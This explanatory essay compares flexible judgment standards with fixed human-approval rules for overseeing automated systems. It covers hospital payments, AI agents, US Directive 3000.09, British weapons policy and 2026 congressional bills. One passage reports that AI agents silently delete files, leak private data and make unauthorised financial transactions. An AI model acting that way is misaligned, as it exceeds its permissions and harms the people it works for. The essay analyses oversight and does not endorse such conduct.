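# Flexible judgment standards and fixed human approval rules in the law of AI oversight

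## Rules, standards and the human role in automated decisions

Human oversight of an automated system means people direct, approve, watch or correct what it does. Laws and official policies require this oversight for weapons, medical software, welfare decisions and, increasingly, artificial intelligence in general. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of over forty government policies that require a human role in algorithmic decisions.

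Lawmakers can write a requirement for human oversight as a flexible standard or a bright-line rule. A flexible standard names a quality, such as "appropriate" human judgment, and leaves someone to decide case by case whether it was present. A bright-line rule fixes its conditions in advance, so that anyone can check compliance without weighing circumstances. The bright-line rule that matters most for human oversight is the approval rule, which bars a system from taking a given action until a person has approved it. American and British policy on autonomous weapons uses a flexible standard, while many critics of that policy want a person to approve each use of force. Lawmakers now face the same choice between a flexible standard and an approval rule for AI.

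### One payment under two laws

Suppose a hospital uses software to pay suppliers' invoices, and the software receives a £40,000 invoice from a supplier the hospital has never paid.

Suppose the law requires a person to approve every payment above £10,000 before the money leaves the account. The software's designer has little to interpret. The program must hold the payment, show it to someone with authority to approve it, and record who released it and when. The finance clerk operating the program should read the invoice before approving the payment, but the rule requires only the approval. If the invoice is fraudulent and the case goes to court, the judge would check whether the rule was followed by comparing the times of approval and payment in the log.

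Suppose instead that the law requires the hospital to exercise appropriate human judgment over its payments. The designer must work out what that means before writing any code. Holding the invoice for a clerk would probably satisfy the requirement, and so might a list of suppliers that the finance director signs each quarter, or a 24-hour delay in which the clerk can cancel the payment. The clerk must decide how much attention this invoice deserves compared with the other nine hundred in the queue. Until a judge rules, the hospital has only a lawyer's guess at what its duty was. To decide whether the hospital's judgment was appropriate, the judge must reconstruct what it knew about the software's errors, what other hospitals do and what further checks would have cost.

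Either law can fail. The hospital would comply with the approval rule even if the clerk released the money without reading what they were approving. This is nominal approval, which a person gives without the time, information or authority needed to assess the act. The flexible standard would let the hospital describe almost any arrangement as appropriate until a court disagreed.

### What rules and standards cost

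The best-known account of this choice is an economic one by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard much of its content afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to create, because lawmakers have to find out in advance what conduct the law should require. A standard takes more work to use, because each person who wants to obey it has to predict how a court will read it, and the court then has to decide what it requires for each act that comes before it.

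A simplified version of the comparison fits on one line. Let F be the extra cost of writing the rule, c the extra cost of each application of the standard, and n the number of applications, which includes every occasion on which someone consults the law before acting. The rule is cheaper when

n × c > F.

In a hypothetical case where a rule takes £2 million of additional study to write and each application of the standard costs £500 more, the rule becomes cheaper overall after 4,000 applications. The uniformity of the conduct also matters, because lawmakers writing rules have to settle each kind of case separately. If the conduct falls into k equally common kinds, each needing its own provision at cost F, rules are cheaper when (n ÷ k) × c > F, where n is the total number of applications and c is the extra cost of applying the standard each time. Driving too fast is common and much the same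 everywhere, so legislatures set speed limits. Carelessness takes thousands of forms, most of them rare, so courts apply a standard of reasonable care.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act on a rule when they can easily work out what it requires than on a standard whose content a court will decide later. A mediocre rule may therefore influence behaviour more effectively than an excellent standard that few people can interpret.

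This clarity comes with two kinds of error. A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to conduct outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct within it. A 30-mile limit makes an offender of a driver who does 35 miles an hour on an empty road at dawn and endangers nobody, but permits a driver to do 28 in fog outside a school, where he may kill a child. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed would sort both drivers correctly, but each case would have to be argued. The hospital's £10,000 threshold has the same faults. It stops the monthly electricity bill, which has been about £12,000 for years, and lets through ten false invoices for £9,900 each. Over-inclusion does further damage in an approval rule, because each needless hold uses up some of the attention that the clerk has for suspicious invoices.

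Lawmakers can reduce both errors by adding detail, for instance by exempting regular suppliers and adding up all payments to a new one. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. Loose arguments about rules and standards often confuse the two by comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard and blaming the crudeness on the use of a rule. An approval rule can cover every act of a machine or only a short list of dangerous ones, and objections to the broad version do not count against the narrow one.

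Legal scholars who apply this analysis to technology disagree. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) favours rules because AI is spreading through ordinary life and the law will apply to it very often. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the clarity of rules becomes a disadvantage when technology changes quickly, because making a new rule is slow and expensive. Both positions fit the same inequality. Rapid change shortens the life of a rule, so n must count only the applications that occur before the rule goes out of date. A requirement to keep a log may stay useful for decades and recover its cost many times over, while a requirement that refers to a particular technique may go out of date before it recovers its cost.

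Automation also makes n hard to count. Software may make 300,000 payments a year although its designer interpreted the law only once, at the start. If a duty concerns how to build the software, n is closer to the number of designers, but if it requires judgment over each payment, n is the number of payments.

### The stages of an automated decision

An automated decision has several stages, and people can take part at any of them. The table follows the hospital's payment.

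| Stage | What a person may do | Usual name for the position |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The finance director decides which bills the software may pay, and up to what sum | On the loop in a broad sense, or "over the loop" |
| Choosing the action | A clerk picks the invoice to pay, or leaves the choice to the software | In the loop, if the software waits for the clerk's choice |
| Approving | A clerk releases a payment that the software is holding | In the loop |
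| Executing | Usually nothing: the software instructs the bank | None |
| Stopping | A clerk cancels a payment that would otherwise go out | On the loop |
| Reviewing | An auditor reads the month's payments and has the settings changed | On the loop in a broad sense, or "over the loop" |

A human is in the loop when the system waits for that person's decision before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. The system does not act if the person is in the loop, but it goes ahead if the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

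The difference can be easy to miss in a system's design. Baum and Laux point to a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before proceeding. This one step on the scale reverses what happens when the human does not respond. If the hospital's clerk is off sick, the £40,000 stays in the account at level five but leaves it at level six.

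Writers on weapons adopted this vocabulary early. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command, weapons whose operator can override them, and weapons that act without any human input. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. US policy categories do not match these terms exactly. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the US directive's term "autonomous weapon system" (roughly, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself) also covers weapons with a human supervisor.

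Usage in law is looser still. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, because most regulators think of the role that way. But they also call this definition misleading, since people shape an algorithmic system at many other points. Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" to a person who sets limits in advance or reviews results afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead calls that person "over the loop".

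Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are of little use until someone names the decision they refer to. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car needs its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses a route that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for the lane change and on the loop for the route. For the braking, the driver can at most adjust the sensitivity beforehand. A statute that required only a human in the loop of a self-driving car would not specify which of these decisions it meant.

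An organisation can meet a flexible standard at any stage. A military force might argue that its commander exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target before launch, and a hospital might point to its supplier list or its monthly audit. An approval rule, by contrast, must specify both the stage at which a person acts and the unit of action they approve. For a weapon, the unit might be a whole mission or a single engagement, meaning one use of force against a target or group of targets. The approver may know little about what will happen if the unit is large, but smaller units may produce more requests than anyone can read.

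### AI agents and frontier AI

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as browsers, code and payment systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe systems that carry out many steps without explicit programming and produce intermediate actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The harms they list include silently deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised financial transactions. Agents often have approval points, where the agent must stop and wait for a person's decision. That person is usually the one who wanted the task done. Developers build agents to find their own way to a goal, so nobody can list every sequence of actions beforehand. This makes it hard for rule-makers to specify in advance which acts need approval.

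Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The law here would bind developers on matters such as testing a model and deciding whether to release it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) notes that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at once, and treats the degree of detail as a separate choice for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A statute can therefore set a flexible duty while a regulator writes precise rules under it. By Kaplow's arithmetic, standards suit frontier AI because it has few developers and the technology changes quickly, whereas rules seem to suit the millions of similar payments and messages that agents send. That arithmetic leaves out how much harm one wrong decision could do, which may matter more than drafting costs for frontier AI.

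### Where the views part

People who accept all of this still disagree about which form to use, and they divide over four questions.

A flexible standard may not constrain anyone. "Appropriate" may turn out to mean whatever an organisation was already doing, and the organisation usually knows better than its regulator what more care would cost. Defenders can answer that "reasonable care" is just as vague and has governed drivers and doctors for generations, but it has done so because courts kept deciding cases and later courts followed them. The comparison is weak where nobody outside the organisation ever rules on what was appropriate, as may happen with a ministry's own weapons policy.

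It is also unclear whether requiring a person's approval leads that person to exercise judgment. According to Baum and Laux, someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without assessing any is in the loop but provides no oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong, makes this more likely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for technical reasons outside the person's control, and warns against making that person the scapegoat. How much this counts against approval rules depends on what the approval is for. Crootof and colleagues list correcting errors as only one of many purposes, along with establishing accountability and adding friction to a process. Hurried approval does little to catch errors, but it identifies someone who can be held accountable and slows the process slightly.

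An approval rule has a limited advantage in proving compliance, because a log can show that approval came before the act but not that anyone thought about it. To establish that, a court would need much the same evidence about training, workload and information as it would under a standard. Guidance can partly reduce the uncertainty of standards, such as the European Union AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an "appropriate level" of robustness. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* proposes supplementing statutes with metrics in non-binding guidance, so that companies can foresee what the law expects of them.

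The last dispute concerns the number and speed of AI actions. Kaplow's argument favours rules for frequent conduct because a rule saves people the work of finding out what the law requires. But an approval rule also adds work each time someone follows it. At one minute each, 10,000 approvals a day take 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that approving each action of an agent on a long task is "impossible by construction", but recommends putting a person in the loop above a certain value or where vulnerable people are affected. Flexible standards are also hard to apply at this scale, because a supervisor who watches thousands of actions needs some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. Baum and Laux expect that limits people set in advance may stay workable after watching and vetoing have become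 too slow, though they leave the full development of that idea to later work.

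## The case for a flexible judgment standard in American and British weapons policy

The United States and Britain rely mainly on decisions people make before a weapon fires. Neither country's policy on autonomous weapons requires a person to approve each engagement. Officials in both countries argue that this approach is more demanding because it makes designers, testers, commanders and operators all answer for how a weapon behaves.

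### Directive 3000.09

The American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which binds the US armed forces and the Pentagon's agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI in national security. The memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a news agency report that draws on the Washington Post. The 2023 version is therefore the latest known.

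The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it may also find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the missile will find only the selected target.

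The directive calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected its targets, and the weapon is autonomous. The definition leaves open how long a group remains the same group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, and it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be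 responsible if a drone strike then violated the law of war.

The directive's main requirement is that semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop". Because the requirement concerns what the design makes possible and covers commanders as well as operators, the relevant judgment may come from someone far from the weapon. The directive separately requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

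Several more specific requirements support this standard. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, and must include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment.

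The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. If a weapon uses AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After initial operational testing, further changes to the software require checks that critical safety features still work. These tests and checks are meant to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the military objective. The directive states that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets.

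### Who must approve a weapon, and when

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, meaning operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The officials must verify seven matters at each review. Before development, these include whether the design allows appropriate judgment, how it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials need evidence that the controls, training and doctrine work. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets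 change substantially.

This procedure is a bright-line rule because an investigator could check whether the right three people approved the weapon before development began, without asking whether their judgment was sound. However, they approve a type of weapon and its intended use, so one approval may cover thousands of engagements over many years.

Four categories are exempt from this senior review:

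- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that leave little time or come in overwhelming numbers, provided they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
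- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by jamming it.

An exempt weapon must still meet the design duty and pass its tests and legal review. Officials must also document why the exemption applies, and a commander needs senior approval to use the weapon outside its exempt purpose.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only that review, so the requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate judgment remain in force. But a waiver removes the only stage at which three senior officials from different parts of the Pentagon must all agree.

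Breaking Defense found no major new limits in the 2023 version, though it had grown from 15 pages to 24. The additions included ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the review process and a working group to support the reviewers. The exemptions grew somewhat. In 2012 they covered onboard defence of crewed platforms and static defence of staffed installations, and the 2023 version added defences networked from elsewhere and the protection of uncrewed vehicles. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as "without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

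Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, presented the update to reporters as a clarification. "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," he said (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), also described the directive's core as unchanged and gave technology, reorganisation and a different security environment as the reasons for the new version.

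### Why "appropriate" and not "in the loop"

According to Just Security's summary, a US statement at the 2016 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva explained that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. A US working paper for the 2018 talks described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level could vary between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between the functions of one weapon, since a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

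The same paper explained why the United States preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine proposes has control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. A commander who studies the target area, chooses the weapon and limits where and when it can attack has exercised judgment even if nobody touches the controls again. On this view, a rule requiring a human in the loop would require the operator's approval but might not ensure that anyone exercises judgment.

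A rule requiring human approval for each attack would also have prohibited or restricted weapons that armed forces already had. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself. A transmitting radar is a fairly distinctive target, and the people who launch a Harpy choose where and when it will search, but the rule would treat it the same as a drone looking for soldiers in a city.

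American officials still talk publicly about keeping humans in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official's assurance that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. The same report describes revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. The official was describing current practice, which can change. A flexible standard's great advantage, or its main danger, is that the armed forces could make this move without changing the wording of the directive's central duty.

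### The British version

Britain takes much the same position in different words. The Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), includes an annex on lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. The annex does not require this involvement to be approval. A person may instead supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting the limits within which it operates.

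JSP 936, the ministry's internal directive on dependable AI, turned this policy into instructions for staff in 2024. It grounds the policy in "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". "Context-appropriate" is as open-ended as "appropriate" in the American text, and ministers have declined to define it further. The British wording can still sound stricter than the American because many campaigners for an approval rule also demand meaningful human control.

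The two countries differ more in who approves a weapon. The American directive names the approvers and lists the categories of weapons they must review. JSP 936 ties the level of approval to the level of risk. The team behind a project assesses its ethical risks, a Responsible AI Senior Officer oversees that work within each major part of the ministry, and more senior people decide on graver risks. This can catch a dangerous system that falls outside every category of weapon, including software that only helps people choose targets. But the process depends on the first assessment, so a team that underrates the risks of its own project may keep it from the people who would have stopped it.

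Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to review the legality of each new weapon. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

### The case for leaving the level open

The first argument for these policies is that the moment before a shot is often a poor time to exercise judgment. An operator may have a few seconds, a small image and no legal advice, while the commander who planned the attack may have had hours, intelligence reports and advice on nearby civilians. The American directive reflects this view by requiring reviewers to check that a weapon allows appropriate judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for it. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2022, before the directive was updated, that its "fundamental approach" remained sound and was a very responsible way to bring autonomy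 into weapons.

Planning also has a weakness, because it relies on information that quickly goes out of date. In the case of the scattered tanks, 20 minutes were enough to invalidate the commander's selection. Early judgment works best when the target stays recognisable and the area stays empty of civilians, as with a warship in open sea. It works much less well for a vehicle on a road that a school bus may also use. The American directive only partly addresses this problem, by requiring weapons to stay within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions.

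Defenders also point out that weapons vary widely, and that a single model can operate differently from one mission to the next. Anduril, an American arms manufacturer, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and according to Just Security they could carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision to engage. The same drone could therefore operate as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on its user's choice. A flexible standard lets a commander keep tighter control of the drone over a town than over open water.

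A flexible standard also has a practical advantage, because an approval has to reach the weapon and jamming may cut the link. Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia had deployed the V2U, an autonomous drone that can work where radio control fails and can reportedly find and attack targets by itself. Under a fixed approval rule, such a drone could not attack after losing contact unless its operator had already approved a target. But Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, suggests that armed forces can sometimes keep human approval and still operate through jamming. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then continue without a signal. Jamming is therefore the strongest objection to an approval rule when nobody can see the target before the link is lost.

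The last argument is that fixed rules go out of date, whereas a standard such as "appropriate" can apply to weapons not yet invented. The history of Directive 3000.09 partly supports this. Its central phrase has needed no change since 2012, while critics now complain about its fixed categories. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only advises a commander may not be covered. Just Security raises a similar doubt about "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for using AI agents to plan and carry out multi-step military operations.

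This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a phrase can survive for years either by adapting well or by excluding so little that nobody needs to change it. How hard a rule is to update also depends on where it is written. A treaty may take a decade to amend, but the deputy secretary of defense can reissue a Pentagon directive with a signature, and the 2026 memorandum requires a review every year. An approval rule in a directive could keep pace with technology if officials carried out those reviews. The argument that fixed rules become obsolete therefore applies more strongly to treaties than to directives.

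### A ship under missile attack

Defending a ship against incoming missiles is the hardest case for an approval rule. If a warship's radar detects eight missiles 24 kilometres away, approaching at 800 metres per second, they will hit in 30 seconds.

The ship's interceptors also fly at 800 metres per second, and its crew wants to hit each missile at least four kilometres away. The missiles reach that distance after 25 seconds, and an interceptor needs five seconds to get there, so the crew must launch by the twentieth second. If the radar takes six seconds to confirm the detection, 14 seconds remain for all human decisions.

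The two forms of duty would divide the work as follows.

| Moment | Duty to allow appropriate judgment | Rule that a person approves each engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the voyage | Engineers test the system, lawyers review it, and the crew trains on it | The same |
| On entering dangerous waters | The captain switches on automatic fire and limits it by direction, height and speed | The captain may set the same limits, but the system can only propose targets |
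| When missiles appear | The system fires, and an operator watches and can stop it | An operator examines each proposal and approves or refuses it |
| If the operator does nothing | The interceptors launch | The interceptors stay on the ship |
| At an inquiry afterwards | Investigators ask whether the settings, training and decision to switch on were appropriate | Investigators ask whether approval came before each launch |

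If each missile is a separate engagement and the operator needs five seconds to assess one, the operator can approve only two launches in 14 seconds, and the other six missiles reach the ship's last defences. More operators would help, though they would need to divide the targets between them without confusion. The operator could instead spend less than two seconds on each approval, but approval would then be nominal, without the judgment the rule is meant to secure.

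If the rule instead treats the eight missiles as one group, the operator has 14 seconds for a single decision. That may be enough to check that the radar has found missiles and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. A second wave would need a second approval. An approval rule can therefore work against a mass attack, but only if its drafters have defined the unit of approval with such an attack in mind.

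Slower missiles leave more time for human approval. For missiles flying at 300 metres per second, the same calculation gives about 55 seconds, enough to examine eleven targets one at a time. They are also easier to confuse with airliners, which cruise at about 250 metres per second. A speed threshold in the software separates airliners clearly from fast missiles but only narrowly from slow ones. A human check is therefore most useful for slow contacts, which also allow more time to make it. A captain under a flexible duty could make approval mandatory for slow contacts and allow automatic fire at fast ones, and a careful review might require this.

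The American directive exempts an operator-supervised system that shoots down missiles to protect a crewed ship from its strictest review, which is done by the three senior officials. The exemption covers defence against time-critical and saturation attacks, and it makes sense if such defences are well understood and their targets are machines. It also limits how far missile defence can support a flexible standard for every weapon, because a country could accept every number in this example and still require human approval for each engagement elsewhere. It would only need to make an exception for missile defence, as the directive does in its own review.

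### Whether "appropriate" has a floor

Critics object that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. If the right level depends on the circumstances, an armed force could eventually conclude that the right level for some weapon is almost none. Just Security found no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct Pentagon denial.

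Defenders answer that the word "appropriate" adds to the minimum requirements set by other rules. The law of war applies whatever a directive says about judgment. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. A weapon that cannot meet those requirements is unlawful to use, however much judgment went into its design. Legal review is supposed to identify such a weapon before anyone fields it, and the senior officials must separately verify that a weapon's design accounts for risks to non-targets.

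That answer is a good reply to the claim that the policy permits anything. A weapon that attacks at random would fail the legal review, the tests and the requirement to keep within its commander's intentions. But these minimum requirements are largely flexible standards too. Lawyers argue over what is "excessive" and "feasible" much as they argue over what is "appropriate". And the law of war, as the United States reads it, limits whom a force may attack and how much care it must take, but does not require a person to assess each target, so a sufficiently accurate weapon might comply without any such assessment. Neither the law nor the review guarantees that a person will make each decision to kill, which some people would want even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

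American diplomacy has kept to the same distinction, accepting human judgment as a general condition but not as an act that must precede each attack. According to IANS, citing the Washington Post, the US and Russian delegations at Geneva in September 2026 forced the removal of a provision in a draft framework that would have required humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. They also removed language requiring weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The text still makes human control and judgment necessary for compliance with international law. Removing the language on predictability and reliability is in tension with the directive's own test requirements, which include confidence that weapons will function as anticipated.

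Reviewers must also be able to refuse a weapon if the review is to serve as a minimum safeguard. They belong to the institution that wants the weapon, which gives them expertise and access to secrets but also a stake in the outcome. The public knows little about what they have approved, refused or waived. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has insisted that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level", according to the Wall Street Journal report *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says* in Hindustan Times. An outsider cannot tell from that statement what a person must do at any level.

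Senators want to write the standard into statute, which may soon give it more legal weight, but the Pentagon may also loosen the rules around it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new Pentagon policy that requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and presents it as a sign that the department would reassess earlier restraints. If the revised directive kept the word "appropriate" but dropped the senior review or widened its exemptions, the wording of the central duty would stay the same, but defenders who say there is a floor would have to rely mostly on the law of war.

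## The case for human approval of each use of force

Few of the best-known critics of American and British policy on autonomous weapons ask for a rule requiring human approval of every engagement. Many want "meaningful human control", which is a flexible standard, and others want to ban whole categories of weapon.

Under an approval rule, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them could not attack a radar until an operator had approved that attack. A duty of meaningful human control might allow the drone to attack without that approval if its commander had chosen an area with one known radar and limited the search to an hour. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably not affect the drone, although the radar's crew might die. A ban on all autonomous weapons would prevent an army from owning it.

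### What campaigners and governments ask for

Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, came closer than most campaigners to proposing an approval rule. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

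Article 36's demand for a positive action works as an approval rule, because no attack can begin until somebody acts. Its demand for adequate information is a flexible standard. The organisation wanted a human to approve each attack, but it accepted that one attack may include several specific targets, so a single command could launch a strike on six parked vehicles. It objected to a weapon that goes on to make further attacks when each needs a new judgment about the target, the surroundings and the effects.

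Governments have mostly asked for less than human approval of each use of force. In 2024 the United Nations collected their views on lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 58 replies from states and international bodies in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Of these, 36 supported a standard of human control and 12 mentioned the need to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The coalition gave no figure for approval of each engagement.

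States' positions differ widely. Cuba wanted to ban the manufacture, possession and use of fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Austria, like the International Committee of the Red Cross, would ban some weapons and require human control over the rest. Bulgaria wanted human control from research to use, but mainly when forces select and attack targets. Australia opposed a human-control standard.

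The UN secretary-general's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists six things that states thought humans must retain, including sufficient information, the ability to limit a weapon's targets and area, and the ability to interrupt it. The list does not include the power to approve each attack, but several states rejected "nominal human input", meaning input that does not materially affect how a weapon selects or engages targets. A provision on human review of AI-identified targets would have gone further, but the American and Russian delegations removed it from the Geneva draft in 2026.

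Campaigners have also moved towards a mix of bans and controls. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged governments to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit certain autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

### The American bills of 2026

Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the US Senate on 17 March. Three other Democratic senators introduced bills in June: Kirsten Gillibrand the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Kelly worked on his bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. In July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs proposed the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the House. None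 of these bills states a general rule that a person must approve each engagement just before it begins.

| Sponsors | What a person must do | Is a person's decision a condition of each use of force? |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" over lethal force | No |
| Gillibrand | Select each target or specific target group | Yes, outside listed exceptions, but the decision may come long before the shot |
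| Kelly and Subramanyam | Be able to understand, supervise and stop the weapon, where its design makes that appropriate | No |
| Schiff | Take responsibility, as commander, for each engagement or class of engagements | Only in some situations, such as an attack on a target nobody has authorised |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | Oversee or approve the decision to use the weapon for a lethal purpose | Not in general, but for five years a person must verify every target |

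Gillibrand's bill comes closest to requiring human approval of each use of force. It would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, but would let it keep semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. An operator selects the targets of these weapons, so a human choice precedes every attack, but the operator need not check the target again before the weapon fires. The bill also requires written approval from a very senior official, but that approval covers a type of AI application and could apply to thousands of attacks.

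Schiff's bill is more strongly worded than Gillibrand's but imposes a looser duty. The responsible commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", but the bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who is unlikely to see individual targets. The weapon would need the commander's review only at certain points, such as before attacking previously unauthorised targets or materially expanding the area of attack. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* overstates this by reporting that a human commander would have the final say on any course of action the weapon took.

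Senator Slotkin's office also promised more than her bill contains. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) announced a ban on autonomous weapons that kill "without human authorization", but those words are not in the bill. The bill would put the Pentagon's existing phrase into statute and add "supervision".

Kelly's bill allows weapons to attack without human approval. It requires the Pentagon's testing director to certify weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision" before anyone fields them.

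The House bill lists "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" as alternatives, so an operator who merely watches would satisfy it. A stricter temporary rule requires a commander or operator, for the first five years, to verify any target with a source that does not rely exclusively on AI. A weapon that chose its own target after launch could comply only if someone then verified that target, presumably before the strike. This rule may be the closest any of the five bills comes to requiring human approval of each target, although the bill's sponsors advertised the broader duty of oversight.

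### Why a person should decide each time

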